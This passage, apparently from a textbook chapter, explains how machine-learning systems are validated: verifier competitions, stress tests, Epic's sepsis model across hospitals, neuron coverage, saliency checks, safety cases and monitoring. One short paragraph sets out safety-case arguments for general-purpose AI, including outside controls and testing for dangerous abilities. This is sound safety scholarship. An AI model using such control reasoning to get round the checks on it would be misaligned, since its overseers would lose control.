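Software that checks every step of a proof answers much of the first objection, because nobody has to read the tedious parts. There is good evidence that such proofs work. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. The errors in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, were in parts that the proof didn't cover. This also supports Fetzer's point, since the proof gave no assurance about those parts.

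Most neural-network verifiers are at an earlier stage, where users have to trust the program. In 2026, eight of the 13 competing programs received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. One program accounted for 955 of these penalties, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples partly to a last-minute bug. The competition tests the verifiers for false proofs by including the logic puzzles, whose answers the designers know in advance, and another benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

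The 1979 objection applies in a new form to the runner-up, Vibecheck. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code and describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that people write largely by prompting an AI model. It received no penalties on a few thousand problems, but that is the kind of evidence proofs were supposed to replace. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal, is to require each verifier to output a proof that a smaller, independent program could check. It then wouldn't matter who or what had written the verifier.

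### "Guaranteed safe" AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an ambitious programme for proofs about AI. It combines a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, a specification of which effects on them are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate may prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

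They argue that society already expects critical infrastructure to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They conclude that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. They also think research could make such guarantees feasible while keeping the systems competitive.

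Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols, while the harms that worry people happen in the physical world, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model of the world it relies on. He doubts that anyone can model the most worrying cases, which involve things as complicated as human bodies, or measure their starting conditions precisely enough. This extends Fetzer's argument from a single computer to the whole environment.

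The drone benchmark's specification concerns the stability of a flying drone, but the "drone" in the proof is a small neural network trained to imitate the physics of a real one. Dickson's objection applies because the 68 completed proofs are about the imitation. The proofs can still be useful, since engineers can measure how far the imitation departs from a real drone and leave a margin for the difference, as they do with approximate models of bridges and aircraft.

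Nobody has a comparable description of the surroundings of a general-purpose assistant, which can send emails and run code on the internet, and "harm" is no easier to define there than "pedestrian". Supporters can reply that when an AI system designs a controller or writes a program, the verifier can check that product instead of the system itself, and the product may be far smaller than the network that made it. This helps with scale, and AI tools like the one behind Vibecheck may make verifiers cheaper to build, but it helps less with deciding what to specify. The programme therefore looks most promising for bounded tasks such as controlling a drone, and much less promising for an assistant that people can ask to do anything.

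Berghoff and colleagues, who work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, think it's unclear whether anyone will ever be able to formally certify an arbitrary AI system. They suggest keeping the networks in safety-critical systems as small as the task allows and, if possible, dividing a system into modules that are easier to analyse. Where guarantees remain only probabilistic, they compare approval to a driving test, which enforces a certain standard even though a person who passes may still cause an accident.

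The comparison is weak because a driving examiner can rely on people seeing in much the same way. If a learner stops for one pedestrian, the examiner can reasonably assume that she would also stop for a pedestrian in a different coat. A network that passes the same test might have learned to respond to the crossing's painted stripes, so its examiner would need evidence for things that the learner's examiner can assume.

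## How is a system validated when test scores are not enough?

An examiner who doubts that a network would stop for a pedestrian in a different coat can test it on photographs of pedestrians in other coats. This is a stress test, which checks one specific behaviour instead of average performance. Developers can also test a model at sites that weren't involved in building it, study its internal activity, examine which parts of an input influenced an output, and record how it performs in use. Each of these methods can reveal faults that a held-out test misses, but can also give misleading results.

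### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test splits the ordinary test set by some characteristic and calculates the metric for each group. A shifted test uses cases from a different source. A contrastive test makes a specific change to an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

Stratified tests take little extra work because they reuse existing cases, but some groups may be very small. The test set for the team's skin-condition model had roughly 4,100 images, of which only 109 showed type V skin, the second darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale. If a model like this classifies 70% of images correctly, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for the whole set and 8.6 points for those 109, so a real five-point gap in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

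For a shifted test, the team used models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from their genes. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so a developer usually picks one from each cluster, more or less arbitrarily. The team built 1,000 models with different picks. All of them did about equally well on new British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British results were almost useless for choosing a model for anyone else. Shifted tests require someone to collect and label new cases, and the results apply only to the shift tested.

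A contrasting example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors diagnose this condition from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. They usually measure it in a routine morning test and order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching. The time of a test can therefore indicate how worried the doctors are.

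D'Amour and colleagues shifted each patient's records by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Fifteen models with similar scores on the original records did worse on the edited ones, and their scores varied more. For two models that differed only in their random seed, the edits mostly changed decisions at different points in patients' stays. The edits also disrupted some medically useful information, since kidney function does vary over the day and the removed tests had some medical value. But in a preliminary check, a model trained without any time stamps scored just as well on ordinary records, so the models didn't need to rely on the time of day.

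Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass others. Among 100 versions of BERT, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, except when two tests measured the same behaviour. A model that handles spelling mistakes may still fail on negation. The researchers recommend building tests around the needs of each application rather than relying on a few standard ones.

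### Tests that need no answer key

CheckList (2020), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, is a set procedure for stress testing language software. The tester makes a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each of three kinds of test. The examples below come from a commercial model that judges whether a text is positive or negative.

| Kind of test | Example | Approximate failure rate |
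|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | "I can't say I recommend the food" is negative | 76% |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't affect the answer | Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a message to an airline | 21% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make a message more positive | 35% |

Templates make these tests quick to write. A sentence pattern with slots for four negations, five verbs and 20 nouns produces 400 test sentences. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The failure rates apply to the test sentences, though, not to the messages customers send. The model in the table doesn't get 76% of real reviews wrong, because few reviews are phrased like the test sentences.

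Invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to know the right answer, which helps when labels are expensive. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) shows an image classifier that recognized a white shark but labelled the mirror image a washbasin. A tester can see that at least one answer is wrong without labelling the picture. Similarly, a self-driving car's steering angle on a given stretch of road shouldn't depend on the lighting.

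Two matching answers may both be wrong, however, and the network that labels every image "healthy" would pass every invariance test. The tester also has to choose changes that don't alter the correct answer. Mirroring a photo of a shark is fine, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, and turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

Ahuja and colleagues also describe differential testing, in which a tester gives several models the same inputs and examines the cases where they disagree. Comparing the detector that used the lung shadow with the one that used the scanner's mark would have flagged 180 people. If both detectors had learned to use the mark, the comparison would have flagged nobody.

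### A sepsis alert in other hospitals

External validation means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where its developer built and tested it. A well-known case involves sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a hospital stay. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites.

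Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, found an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Their published counts for an alert threshold of 6 give this confusion matrix:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
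| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the flagged patients who had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

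Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis cases were labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

The timing of predictions also matters. A later University of Michigan study of 77,000 patients, described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), found that the model looked accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when their doctors already suspected it. Like the pneumothorax detector that relied on chest drains, the model receives input that includes traces of a diagnosis someone else has begun to make.

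The AUC was also low outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and got an AUC of 0.65. But chance couldn't explain 99.7% of the variation between sites, so no hospital should have expected to get 0.65 itself. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

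Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was higher than the original's at all four. The table shows the results when each health system sets its threshold to catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | False positive rate | Precision |
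|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds don't transfer between sites either. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

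The recall of 60% is also a favorable estimate. The second version can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before one was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the recall there to 42%.

Each health system had also fine-tuned the model on its own past records. The results are good evidence of how well the tuned copies work, but not of how well the model would work at a hospital that installed it without fine-tuning it. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own validation, which takes staff, data and an agreed definition of sepsis. The hospital can then also measure calibration and net benefit, as Van Calster's team recommends.

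AUC also depends on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the model's second version when each patient counts once, and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The per-patient figure suits a decision about whom to put on a watchlist, but the per-prediction figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act now on one high score.

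### Which inputs should a tester try?

Engineers who test handwritten programs often measure coverage. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's statements that ran at least once during testing. A test can't reveal a bug in a line that never ran. One European standard for space software requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

Statement coverage is useless for a neural network, since a single image can make every line of its code run. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage. In its simplest form, this is the share of neurons, the network's basic computing units, whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input.

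Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divide that range into k equal sections. The coverage of a test set is then

sections reached by at least one test input / (k × number of neurons).

Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and that range is split into k = 5 equal sections. Four test images that produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 7 reach three of the five sections, or 60%. An output of 12 would count separately, as a corner case outside the training range. *DeepGauge* found that ordinary test sets mostly stay within the training range, and that adding adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network) raised coverage.

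That result doesn't show that a tester who aims for high coverage will find more faults. The altered images came from methods designed to cause errors, and they also happened to produce unusual neuron outputs. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that coverage doesn't necessarily rise when a tester adds more misclassified inputs. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the test images less natural.

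The analogy with programs probably fails because a bug is on a particular line, whereas a network's mistake comes from many neurons acting together. A test set can exercise every neuron fully without ever producing the combination that causes the mistake. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a network is correct, though low coverage may still indicate that the test images are too alike.

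*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* recommends choosing test inputs near the decision boundary, where the model is least sure of the class. The simplest method is to run the model on a large pool of unlabelled images and pick those whose most probable class has the lowest probability. Another is to run the model several times with random neurons switched off and pick the images for which the output varies most. These uncertainty measures had a correlation of about 0.4 with misclassification on real images. For one data set, retraining on the selected images improved accuracy by up to 80% more than retraining on a random selection did, and for the other by up to 29% more.

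Checking the images a model is least certain about can save a lot of labelling. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of all images but 20% of the least certain ones. Labelling 1,000 random images would reveal about 20 errors, while labelling the 1,000 most uncertain ones would reveal about 200. But the model's 80% accuracy on those uncertain images isn't its overall accuracy, and this method can't find mistakes made with high confidence. For example, a pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains may predict with high confidence that a patient with an untreated pneumothorax is healthy. A random sample is therefore still necessary.

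### Explanations of single outputs

The heatmaps that exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag came from an attribution method, which gives each part of an input a share of the credit for one output. Different attribution methods can give different results for the same model, even when each is calculated correctly.

If a detector flags anyone with a lung shadow or a scanner's mark, and a patient has both, removing either one alone doesn't change the output. A method that removes one feature at a time therefore gives each zero credit, and a doctor who saw only that result might conclude that the mark was harmless. A feature's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is its average effect over every order in which the features can be added. Here, whichever feature is added first triggers the flag, and each comes first in half the orders, so each gets a credit of one half.

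A worse problem is that some methods produce heatmaps that depend little on what the network's later layers have learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same heatmaps even with the later layers randomized. These heatmaps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the check.

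Passing this check doesn't prove that a method works, because uninformative heatmaps can also do well on it, as Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023. They add that randomizing the later layers leaves the strongest signals from earlier layers largely in place, so even a good heatmap should change only partly.

In 2022, Adebayo and another team tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they don't already suspect, using models trained on images with planted cues. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially when it was something like a blurred background. They also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model didn't use. Attribution methods are therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A tester can confirm a hypothesis by editing the input or the activations, as in the horse and taxi experiments.

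### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether the evidence for a system is enough. In aviation, railways and nuclear power, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

The main claim for a sepsis alert might be that it's acceptably safe for adult patients at one named hospital, provided that a nurse checks each alert. A short version of the case could look like this:

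| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The alert finds enough cases before doctors suspect them | Recall and lead time on the hospital's own recent patients | Excluding cases from the first hour |
| No group of patients does much worse | The same figures by age, sex, ward and illness | Groups too small to measure, or nobody recorded them |
| Staff can handle the false alarms | Alerts per shift, and the time each one takes | Nurses start to dismiss alerts unread |
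| Patients whom the alert misses still get normal care | Observation of ward rounds before and after installation | Staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance |
| Staff will notice if the alert gets worse | A monitoring plan with a named person in charge | Nobody has the authority to switch it off |

Aggregate metrics support the first two claims directly. The others are mostly about people and procedures, and an excellent AUC can't make up for a failure in any of them. If the main claim needs all five to be true, and an assessor considers each 95% likely and independent of the others, the main claim is only 77% likely. The evidence column could also include a mathematical proof, such as one for a property of a small controller, with the proof's assumptions listed as further claims.

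The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, which is an obvious weakness. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. Listing what would undermine each claim and giving the case to independent reviewers make such oversights less likely.

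UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, is built around the safety case, a well-supported argument that the vehicle is safe. It includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls for the developer to consider. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case's claims still hold once vehicles are on the road. The standard sets no pass mark, such as a required number of miles or a maximum error rate for detecting pedestrians. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgement.

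Researchers have begun to adapt the approach to general-purpose AI, for which nobody can list every use. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument: that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted to behave well even though it could cause harm, and that a credible AI advisor's assessment supports its safety. Tests of dangerous abilities can support the first argument if the testers have tried hard enough to bring those abilities out. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on the other three, which ordinary benchmark scores support much less.

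### What the EU AI Act asks providers to declare

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment or credit assessment. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't prescribe a metric or a minimum score. Article 9 requires providers to test systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand.

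A declared figure can be correct but misleading. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 was correct for its own test sites and definition of sepsis. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. A buyer would learn most from a declaration that also stated where the test cases came from, how the provider labelled them and which threshold it used. The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale.

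### Monitoring after deployment

A model's accuracy can change after launch even if its parameters stay the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) points out that patients, treatments and measurement methods change over time, so every model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one. The simplest kind of monitoring compares new inputs with the training data. It needs no labels and can reveal a new scanner within days, but it can't show whether the model now makes more mistakes.

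A model's mistakes can't be measured until the outcomes are known, which may take a long time. A hospital has to wait a month to check a prediction of 30-day survival, and much longer to learn whether a cancer has returned. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also checking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. A decline in that performance would be an early warning, although a model could get worse at predicting later deaths without getting worse at predicting early ones.

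Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a model predicts which of 10,000 patients will deteriorate, with the same counts as the screening detector: 80 true positives, 20 misses and 198 false alarms. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent deterioration in half of the 80. The hospital now records those 40 patients as false alarms, leaving 40 true positives and 238 false alarms. Measured precision falls from 28.8% to 14.4% and measured recall from 80% to 67% because the treatment worked, although the model is as good as before.

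*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding Medical Interventions* (2026) reports a simulation based on a published model. The measured AUC dropped significantly as doctors acted on more of the predictions and their treatment became more effective, although the model's true performance stayed the same. A hospital that relied on the measured AUC might abandon a useful model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) discusses models that instead predict what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment. Researchers can build these from randomized trials, or from ordinary records if they adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, which is hard to do completely.

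The error can also go the other way. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as septic only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as septic and the alert more likely to look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

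Some labels never arrive. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and most people who ask a chatbot a question never report whether the answer was right. In the original screening example, a clinic might give a confirmatory test only to the 278 people with a positive result. It would learn that 80 of them were sick, which gives the precision, but it wouldn't know how many of the 9,722 people it had sent home were sick.

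The clinic could estimate how many sick people its detector missed by testing a random 1,000 of the 9,722 people the detector called healthy. If 20 of the 9,722 were sick, the clinic would expect to find about two. That result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 61 missed patients, so the clinic could not rule out a recall as low as 57%, even though the true recall is 80%. To narrow that range, it would have to test thousands more of these people.
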